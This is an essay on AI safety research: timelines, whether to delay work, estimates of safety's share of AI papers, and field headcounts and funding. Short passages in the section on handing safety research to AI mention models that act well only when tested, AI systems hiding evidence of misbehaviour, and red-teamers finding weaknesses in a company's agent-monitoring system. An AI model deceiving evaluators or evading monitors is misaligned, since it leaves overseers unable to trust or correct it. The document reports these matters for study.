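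Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises a sceptical argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Patel in effect replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. Smith says the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR's figures support Patel's view for the past year, but they don't show which effect will be stronger over the next five years.

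The date also depends partly on what people decide. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence backed a joint statement, printed in the newsletter of Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, which said that society may need the option to gain time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Smith is unimpressed, and calculates that halving the pace would only move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But a delay of a few years could be enough for the six-year programme to finish in time. If a capability due at the end of 2030 took twice as long from now, it would arrive at the end of 2034, and the programme would finish two years before it instead of two years after.

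### The case that society will adopt AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect more time even if the laboratories move fast. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products, and they expect the last to take decades. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them.

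Slow adoption is a serious argument against urgency. A model can't misdiagnose patients until hospitals use it, and hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm, because of laws, liability and the need for reliability. Gradual adoption also lets researchers see which failures happen, so those who wait can work on real problems instead of guesses. Nearsightedness is then a strong reason to wait, and most safety research becomes a steady branch of engineering with no single deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research on AI risks, since it would reduce uncertainty.

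Narayanan restated the position in a July 2026 conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The view is weakest on that exception, because AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or banks before they use their own models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) observes that the leading laboratories have begun automating large parts of their research, and that this will happen almost entirely out of public view. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, so testing them just before release isn't enough.

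METR's later findings make it harder to treat Narayanan's exception as remote, but they don't show that it has come true. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. A doubling of progress on benchmarks is also compatible with slow adoption everywhere else.

Smith argues, citing research on electrification and computerised machines, that a technology often spreads slowly until it is useful enough to adopt, and then spreads quickly. If AI follows that pattern, a few years of slow adoption are little guide to how fast it will spread in the next few.

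Misuse depends even less on wide adoption. A criminal group can use a model for fraud or a cyberattack without a hospital's approval or a redesigned factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences are often outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails. They may well be right, but somebody still has to build those defences before attackers get the new ability. Slow adoption is therefore a much better reason to delay research on AI in hospitals than to delay research on AI-assisted attacks.

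### Should safety research wait for AI to do it?

Ord listed better tools as one reason to delay specific research, and AI may be the best tool yet. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). If such a system can soon do a doctoral student's year of work in a week, paying the student now looks wasteful.

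Suppose AI doubles the speed of every step in the six-year programme from December 2028. A laboratory that waits until then finishes in three years, in December 2031, a year earlier than the original plan. A laboratory that starts now does two years of work at the old speed and the remaining four years' worth in two, so it finishes in December 2030. Waiting therefore saves one year of salaries but delays the result by a year. If the first two years of work turn out to be useless, however, both laboratories finish in December 2031 and the one that waited has spent less, so the argument again depends on nearsightedness.

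Losing a year to save money would be sensible if a capability arrives at the start of 2040, because the delay would do no harm, but if it arrives in mid-2031, the lost year would matter far more than the savings.

The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. METR's estimate covers tasks with results that are easy to check. Similarly, Patel argues that AI has overtaken people wherever it could practise thousands of times against known answers. Much safety research has no such answers. Suppose an AI system reports that a new model is honest, and the model passes every test. The model might be honest, or it might behave well only when it can tell that people are testing it. A human researcher who can't distinguish these cases can't tell whether the AI's report is correct.

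People therefore need to be able to check safety research before they can safely hand it over, and their present tools have gaps. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical to security. The same month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

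This reply justifies doing only some safety research now. Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can verify a formal proof whoever wrote it, and people can rerun an experiment that an AI system designed. Work of that kind can wait if money is short. Methods for detecting deception, monitoring AI agents and testing AI-written research are more urgent because people will need them as soon as the cheap AI labour becomes available.

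*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that progress could accelerate just as AI systems gain extremely dangerous abilities and earlier alignment methods stop working. There might then be only a short period in which AI is skilled enough to do safety research and people can still trust it to.

Smith doubts that even an early start would help. He thinks alignment research might keep up with steady progress, but that a sudden explosion would immediately outpace it, and a superintelligent AI would then determine its own alignment. His objection is more about tractability than timing. If he is right, early research is worth funding mainly in case progress stays gradual enough for people to use the results.

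## How much AI research is about safety and security?

Published estimates of the share of AI research that is about safety range from about 2% to about 12%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the lower estimate, which covers AI articles of every kind published from 2018 to 2023. The higher estimate comes from a keyword search of papers at leading conferences in 2025. The two are compatible because they cover different papers and define safety differently. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has also risen steeply since 2023, and the lower estimate is based mostly on papers from before that rise.

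### How a research tracker works

A research tracker calculates safety's share of AI research by dividing the number of safety papers by the number of AI papers, so an unusual choice about which papers to count as either changes the share.

The tracker's papers come from a corpus, or collection, of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO, which is part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built it by combining several databases. Machine-learning models pick out the articles about AI. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), these models were trained on the subject tags on arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and only run on articles with an English title or abstract.

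For its tracker, ETO defines safety research as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, bias, explaining a system's decisions, and keeping its goals in line with people's intentions. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, most work on public policy, and most work on training AI without exposing private data. An article must also be mainly about safety, so a paper on another topic doesn't count just because it includes a short impact assessment.

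There were too many articles, more than a million, to apply this definition by hand, so ETO trained a program called a classifier to sort them into safety and everything else. CSET staff first labelled some articles. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those whose labels were right at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to label another set of articles, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the corpus.

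Small error rates matter because safety papers are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly labels 1% of the others as safety papers will count 1,800 + 980 = 2,780 safety papers. It classifies almost 99% of the papers correctly but puts the safety share at 2.8% instead of 2%. ETO acknowledges that its classifier sometimes produces false positives and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

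To find safety papers, Toner and Acharya searched a map of papers linked by citations for clusters with many safety papers in them. This method finds established research communities but can miss a safety paper in a cluster about something else. Most of the newer trackers use a language model to check each paper's title and abstract against the definition.

### The main counts

ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles published from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

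ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data to 2024, and the new country tables allow an estimate of safety's share of AI research for 2019–2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The matching table for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.8 million AI articles. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of all AI articles.

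The rise from 2% to 3% may reflect changes in the data as much as growth in safety research. If 45,000 articles were 2% of AI research in 2018–2023, the total was about 2.25 million, which is more than the 1.8 million in 2019–2024 even though AI research was growing. Rounding could explain some of the gap, but ETO had also revised its corpus and may now count fewer articles as AI, which would by itself raise safety's share.

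A 2026 tracker covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences that accept 20–30% of submissions. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into safety, reliability, ethics and general AI research. It classified 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including those three. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference tracker gives a similar 6.1% for 2025, and both give 1.5% for 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent counts, because the two counts include many of the same papers, sort them into nearly identical sets of four classes, and use language models from DeepSeek.

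In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers (2.8% of the total) that used only safety keywords and 609 that used both kinds.

The 12% figure comes from *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. The keywords included "safe", "harm" and "risk", and terms for subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Matches rose from about 600 papers (9%) in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025.

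*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged from the titles alone which were about safety. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

| Count | What it covers | Definition of safety | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
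| ETO, 2018–2023 | English-language AI articles of every kind | Broad, includes bias and robustness | About 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | The same, from a revised corpus | The same | About 3%, worked out from country tables |
| Three-conference tracker, 2019–2026 | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow, centred on advanced AI | 4.2% overall, from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Silva, 2020–2025 | Ten conferences | Narrow, centred on advanced AI | 3.1% overall, from 0.5% to 6.4% |
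| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | Twelve conferences, with workshops | Broad, but separate from ethics | 2.8% overall |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022–2025 | Leading conferences | Very broad, includes factual accuracy and hate speech | From 9% to 12% |
| Finke, up to 2025 | 378 publications from three companies | Left to a language model | Up at OpenAI and DeepMind, down at Anthropic |

### Why the counts differ

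ETO's total for AI research includes papers that apply AI to other fields. Nearly 200,000 of the articles from 2019–2024, about 10%, apply it to medicine. A paper that uses a standard neural network to find tumours counts as AI research, even if its authors don't design AI. Without the medical papers, safety's share would be about 3.4% instead of 3%, assuming that none of them is about safety.

The conferences, by contrast, attract the people who build and study the newest models, which most worry safety researchers. These conferences also publish only a very small part of the literature. The three-conference tracker found 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, while ETO's tables imply almost a hundred times as many. The number of safety papers at the conferences could therefore rise steeply and barely change ETO's total.

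The worldwide share also depends on which countries publish the most AI research. In ETO's latest tables, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. China publishes more AI articles than any other country, and its output grew by 119% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for the United States. As China publishes a growing part of all AI research, the worldwide share could fall even if the share in each country stayed the same. The Chinese figure is less reliable than the American one because ETO leaves out articles that appear only in Chinese.

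The estimated share of safety research depends at least as much on how safety is defined as on which venues are counted. Silva's overall share of 3.1% is close to Roytburg and Miller's 2.8%, but the two counts mostly contain different papers. Silva looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. *Whose Safety?* classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two counts agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

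ETO would count a paper on stickers that make a car misread a stop sign as safety research, because ETO includes attacks on image-recognition systems. Silva would put that paper under reliability, but would count a paper on attacking a chatbot as safety. Silva had a sensible reason for this rule, which was to measure the kind of safety that AI companies' own policies cover, such as misuse and loss of control. But the rule also means that someone who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 counts as having moved into safety research without changing their research question. Shifts like this probably account for some of the growth in the narrow counts.

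A broad definition can therefore make the field look larger but slower-growing. Between 2022 and 2025, the share measured by Chalkidis and Søgaard grew by a third, while the share in the three-conference tracker grew sixfold. Chalkidis and Søgaard include research on discrimination and factual accuracy, which was already common in 2022, so their total had less room to multiply.

None of these counts gives a combined share for safety and security. ETO's 2026 update added separate pages on adversarial machine learning (attacks on AI models and defences against them) and on AI in cybersecurity. But the safety total already includes work on malicious inputs, so adding the totals together would count many papers on attacks twice.

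Nearly all the counts rely on titles and abstracts, which authors word partly to attract readers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows how badly keywords can mislead. The word "interpretability" alone matched almost all of general machine learning, so its author switched to narrower terms. The number of papers mentioning reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but by 2025 it was a standard way to make any chatbot more useful.

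Language models handle ambiguous words better, but they are less reliable on papers in which safety is one aim among several. Silva had a second model repeat the classification. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics, but on only 85% when deciding whether that concern was central enough to count, and much of that 85% could have come from chance. One author then reviewed the disagreements about centrality by hand and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Silva also compared the first, looser selection of papers with the final one. Both rose in the same way over time, so the stricter test didn't create the trend.

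Unpublished research is harder to account for. ETO's *Documentation* warns that companies and armed forces may never write up much of their work, and that nobody knows how including it would change the figures. Commenters on Finke's post argued that AI companies rarely publish research that would make their best models more capable, but are more willing to publish safety work. If so, safety makes up a larger share of a company's papers than of its research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which has the opposite effect of making safety look like a smaller part of its work.

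Finke's count for Anthropic left out many safety posts because the company puts them on a separate website that the count didn't cover. Finke accepted this criticism and planned to add the posts. He had also warned that the apparent fall might only mean that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more.

### What an average hides

The overall share of 4.2% in the three-conference tracker describes only one of its eight years well.

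| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | Papers about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,692 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,643 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,643 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,950 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 10,980 |

Safety made up 0.9% of the papers from 2019 to 2023 and 6.4% from 2024 to 2026. The overall average of 4.2% therefore understates the recent share by about a third. The average would be even lower if the conferences hadn't grown so much, because their growth gives recent years more weight.

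The 25-fold rise in the yearly share is also sensitive to a few mistakes, because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the language model missed three safety papers from that year, the true rise would be about 19-fold. If it wrongly included three of the nine, the rise would be about 37-fold. The rise from 1.5% to 8.3% since 2023 is much less sensitive to such mistakes because it starts from 101 papers.

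ETO's 2% is also an average over several years, but growth on this scale would still show up in it. The first edition of ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. At 2% of the total, that implies about 250,000 AI articles a year. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that yearly safety output rose from around 1,800 articles to over 7,000. Even if AI research as a whole hadn't grown, the share in 2022 would have been only about 3%, or somewhat under 4% if ETO had rounded 2.5% down to 2%. AI research did grow, so the true figure was probably lower.

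The bigger problem is that the data are old. The first edition's data ended in 2022, when safety's share at the three conferences was still 1%. Almost all of the rise at the conferences came after ChatGPT's release at the end of that year. The second edition added only 2023, in which ETO noticed an especially big jump.

ETO's newer tables show that safety's share of AI research has also been growing outside the conferences, though much more slowly. In all nine countries that appear in the tables for both safety and AI as a whole, safety research grew faster than AI research overall between 2019 and 2024. In the United States, safety articles increased by 66% and AI articles by 35%, so safety's share rose by about a quarter. In China, the share roughly doubled. The figures for the latest years may still change because databases take time to add new articles, but this delay distorts totals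 more than shares, unless safety papers are added unusually early or late.

### How people have used the figures

The 2% figure reached the press in April 2024, when ETO gave its first results exclusively to the news site Semafor. Semafor wrote that there seemed to be "more talk about safety than hard data" and that the result raised questions about public and private priorities. In the newsletter piece *A new study finds little research on AI safety*, Albergotti (2024) presented the 2% as a sign that safety research was "outgunned".

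Two days later DailyAI went further, describing safety as a tiny minority of "the industry's research focus" and concluding that universities, governments, companies and funders needed to invest more. ETO's post supports neither statement. The corpus includes research from universities and public institutes and excludes companies' unpublished work, so the figure can't describe industry's priorities. ETO also made no recommendation about spending. It did, however, call safety research "a drop in the bucket", which makes it very easy to infer from the small share that the problem is neglected.

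Semafor's article also noted that people who think the risks are overblown might consider 30,000 safety papers a lot for such a young technology. It asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before Ford sold the first Model T. Readers could therefore take the same count as evidence that researchers were doing too little or that they were already doing plenty.

Semafor disclosed that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is a prominent supporter of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome evidence that the field is neglected. But ETO used a broad definition that includes bias and ordinary reliability, which makes the field look larger. Counting only research on extreme risks would have produced a smaller share from the same data.

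The three-conference tracker, by contrast, reports substantial growth in the field and suggests that funders should now try to improve the quality and range of safety research instead of only increasing the number of papers and researchers. It also warns that its counts miss workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The tracker therefore measures how far safety has entered mainstream AI research better than it measures the field as a whole.

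Silva sees the growth as a problem, arguing that a narrow idea of safety is coming to dominate the field while research on racial harm remains marginal. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, but ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout.

A research field can grow very fast and still be too small. It is therefore a mistake to use the old 2% figure to deny that there has been any growth, or the latest 8.3% figure to claim that the shortage is over.

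### How large should the share be?

Nobody has a well-supported answer. Finke believes safety should make up a very high share of AI companies' research, but says the right level is not easy to determine and aims only to measure the current share.

Article counts alone don't show whether safety is neglected compared with other subjects. ETO counts roughly 23,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 on autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines. That is less than half the number on safety, but judging which subject is more neglected also requires knowing which questions remain open in each and how much good answering them would do.

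Safety's share of AI research also depends on how much unrelated work is published. If medical researchers published another 1.8 million articles on using AI to read scans, the share would fall from 3% to 1.5%, but the amount of safety research wouldn't change and the dangers from advanced AI would be much the same. In the 80,000 Hours formula, the value of one more researcher depends on how many people already work on the problem, not on their share of a larger field.

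Safety's share of AI research is still worth tracking. If each advance in AI creates new ways for systems to fail, safety research has to keep pace with the rest of the field, and a falling share would be a warning that it isn't. At the conferences, the share has risen a great deal. They accepted about 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, and 11 for every safety paper in 2026.

The share of AI research that safety needs depends on whether safety results carry over from one system to the next. If a method of detecting deception worked on every model, researchers would need to invent it only once, and safety's share could then fall without harm. But safeguards that researchers have to rebuild for each new model require more work as the number of models grows. If most safeguards are like this, even a rising share might not be enough.

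The number of papers is also a poor guide to what they achieve. A paper that took two years counts the same as one that took a month. Silva found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, while fewer than 1% drew evidence from systems in use. Safety's share of conference papers could therefore double again without anyone learning whether the new safeguards work outside the laboratory. Still, benchmarks are often the quickest way to compare methods, and some dangers are better studied before a system reaches the public.

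## How many people and how much money does the field have?

In 2025, about 1,100 people worked at organisations devoted to AI safety, and philanthropies gave the field roughly $570 million. The headcount excludes many of the people who write safety papers, and the funding figure excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Philanthropic funding may more than triple in 2026, which is much faster than staff numbers have been growing.

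### A count by organisation

The best-known headcount comes from Stephen McAleese, who first published it in 2022 and updated it in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated each one's full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time person, or the same amount shared among part-time workers. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation.

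| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | about 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | about 500 |
| Total | 400 | about 1,100 |

Some of the people in the second row campaign for laws and don't do research. McAleese put only five organisations, with 21 FTEs between them, in his AI security category, so his total is a poor guide to how many people protect AI systems from attack.

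Part of the growth since 2022 could be organisations that McAleese missed the first time. This doesn't explain most of the technical growth, because organisations that started in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 technical FTEs. Even if every older organisation had already reached its present size in 2022, technical staff would have grown by more than half since then.

McAleese's two headcounts imply growth of about 26% a year for technical staff and 40% for the field as a whole. McAleese also fitted a curve to the years since 2010, which gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff. The curve understates growth because it counts each organisation at its current size from the year it was founded, which makes the early field look too big. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from the start. One commenter compared the 21% figure with growth of perhaps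 30–40% a year among researchers who make AI more capable, and suggested that safety was falling behind.

### People outside the safety organisations

Commenters pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety, and he agreed. This leaves out, for example, a university researcher who studies deception in language models but whose group isn't labelled a safety group. Commenters also noticed that few Chinese groups were on the list. In other places the count was too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed with 25 FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

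Other available figures are mostly higher than McAleese's. For example, McAleese listed 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, reports over 100 in its accounts for 2025–26, although some may have joined after McAleese's count.

The gap is larger at AI companies. McAleese listed 105 technical and governance staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, gives 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai included people on temporary safety fellowships and participants in bug bounties, which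 pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still called the estimates too low, but declined to give their own.

Conference papers suggest that a count by organisation misses even more people in universities. The tracker that found safety's share of papers rising at three leading conferences also searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers it could check from 2026, or 16%, had such a connection, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The tracker probably missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure by only a percentage point or two.

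Papers can't be converted directly into staff, since someone may write one safety paper and spend the rest of the year on something else. If each of the other 804 papers took one to two person-years of work, they would represent about 800 to 1,600 FTEs and bring the total to between 1,900 and 2,700. This estimate is rough. McAleese counted some university groups, which makes the total too high, but the 2026 papers don't yet include those from NeurIPS, and many researchers publish elsewhere.

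80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reaches a similar figure by judgement. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Not all of them work on the article's subject, the risk that AI systems will seek power. The two figures can both be right because they count different groups of people.

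Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the organisations on McAleese's list kept growing by 21% to 40% a year, they would have about 1,300 to 1,500 FTEs by late 2026.

Whether a few thousand people is a small number depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. McAleese prefers to compare AI safety with focused technical projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he says had about 3,000 researchers. He concludes that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking. The genome project also had a well-defined end point, which AI safety lacks. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

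### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic funding is the easiest kind to add up. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much 13 funders gave in 2025 and how much, as of 1 November, they were expected to give in 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, describes many of the numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409 million | $1 billion |
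| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
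| Seven others | | about $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another. For instance, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The totals also include some work on other subjects. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

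The expected figures for 2026 are less certain than those for 2025. An earlier version of the table, published that summer, put Longview at $350 million instead of $200 million, because the compiler had doubled a half-year figure. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in grants to make society resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them.

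The rise at Coefficient Giving is better documented. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's 2025 figure is higher because it adds up the public grants of two funds with a slightly wider scope.

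A billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for research over several years. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million, for example, covers two years, and the forecasting and data organisation Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

The field also depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and may provide about 54% in 2026. If it stopped funding a subject, few others could replace that money.

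### Governments and companies

Britain publishes unusually clear figures. DSIT budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers the same four years, the institute will have an average of £90 million a year.

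The government's headline figure for AI security was much larger. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts it at over £415 million. But this includes £165 million for biosecurity, part of which will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats. The laboratory's work isn't research on the safety of AI. The package also includes £130 million for a national cyber defence scheme and a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, which may pay for both AI security research and ordinary defence.

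American public funding is harder to total. One programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation run jointly and which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its latest call offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

AI companies' spending on their own safety research is the biggest unknown. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai found costs $1 million a year, including computing, the four companies would be spending about $370 million, roughly two-thirds of what the listed philanthropies gave in 2025. At $3 million each, they would be spending about twice as much as the philanthropies. Both costs per person are guesses, but they show why a funding total that leaves out the companies could be badly wrong.

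Companies' promises are a poor substitute for records of what they spent. Mint notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of future systems, but the team was gone within a year. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

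### The thousand-to-one ratio

People often say that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* attributes this ratio to 80,000 Hours. The profile it summarises dates from 2022, and its author, Benjamin Hilton, said when he introduced it that it mainly represented his own views. In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced it with a new profile, whose section on neglectedness compares numbers of people instead of spending.

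The old ratio of $1,000 spent on capabilities for every $1 spent on safety shouldn't be applied to 2026 without a new calculation. If philanthropies alone give $1.85 billion to safety, that ratio would require $1.85 trillion of spending on capabilities, and even more after adding government and company spending on safety.

Any new calculation has to define spending on capabilities. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on data centres and chips, $10 billion on research to improve its models, and $100 million on safety. It spends 1,000 times as much on capital as on safety, but only 100 times as much on capabilities research. The lower ratio compares research with research more fairly, since data centres also serve customers. The higher ratio may be a better guide to how quickly AI is spreading.

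The same comparison can be made with actual figures for British public spending, although the broad total mixes capital with other spending. The AI Security Institute's original £240 million came out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The rest of the plan's budget, which includes a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research, is about 7.3 times the institute's. For research alone, UKRI, the main public funder of research, has £1.6 billion for AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, or 6.7 times the institute's budget.

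The choice of denominator makes little difference because the two British totals are similar. The extra £120 million for the institute has a larger effect. If it covers the same four years, the ratio of UKRI's budget to the institute's funding falls from 6.7 to 4.4. The ratio doesn't measure all British safety research, because UKRI may fund some of it too.

Glass.ai's figures imply that the four companies have about 28 other employees for each safety employee. Many of those 28 work in sales, law or administration, so there must be fewer than 28 capabilities researchers per safety researcher. Neither these ratios nor shares of publications can show how much an extra researcher would achieve.

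### Are people or money in short supply?

The field seems to have plenty of beginners. Most enter through fellowships, temporary programmes in which newcomers do research with a mentor. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. Many of the programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

That is about twice the number of staff McAleese counted in 2025. If the organisations on his list grow by 21–40% a year, they would add only about 230 to 440 jobs, enough for a tenth to a fifth of the graduates. Other graduates will join universities or companies not on the list, do a second fellowship, or replace staff who leave. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. It would be surprising if every programme matched that in 2026.

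Experienced people are much harder to find than beginners. Hiring managers told MATS that they lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for recruits who could already work independently. Adding more beginners can't fix this shortage and may make it worse. Organisations also struggle to hire people who can run their finances, recruitment and daily operations, and the fellowships mostly select for research ability. Very few programmes train people for AI security, yet in one recent analysis nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills.

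Lack of money was a more common complaint in 2025. That October, Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that total funding was still too low. Eleven months later, it wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time", and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. These statements are compatible because a funder can lack the staff to spend its own money and still want more money in the field.

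The totals also suggest that money isn't the only thing holding the field back. Philanthropic money came to about $510,000 per person on McAleese's list in 2025. If the listed funders give $1.85 billion in 2026 and the number of staff grows by 21–40%, that figure will rise to between $1.2 million and $1.4 million. Much of the money will pay for computing, later years or people outside the list, so the increase doesn't mean that organisations have plenty of cash.

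Some good projects still go unfunded. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but it had only enough money for 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny fraction of the field's expected funding for the year. Some of them may have found money elsewhere.

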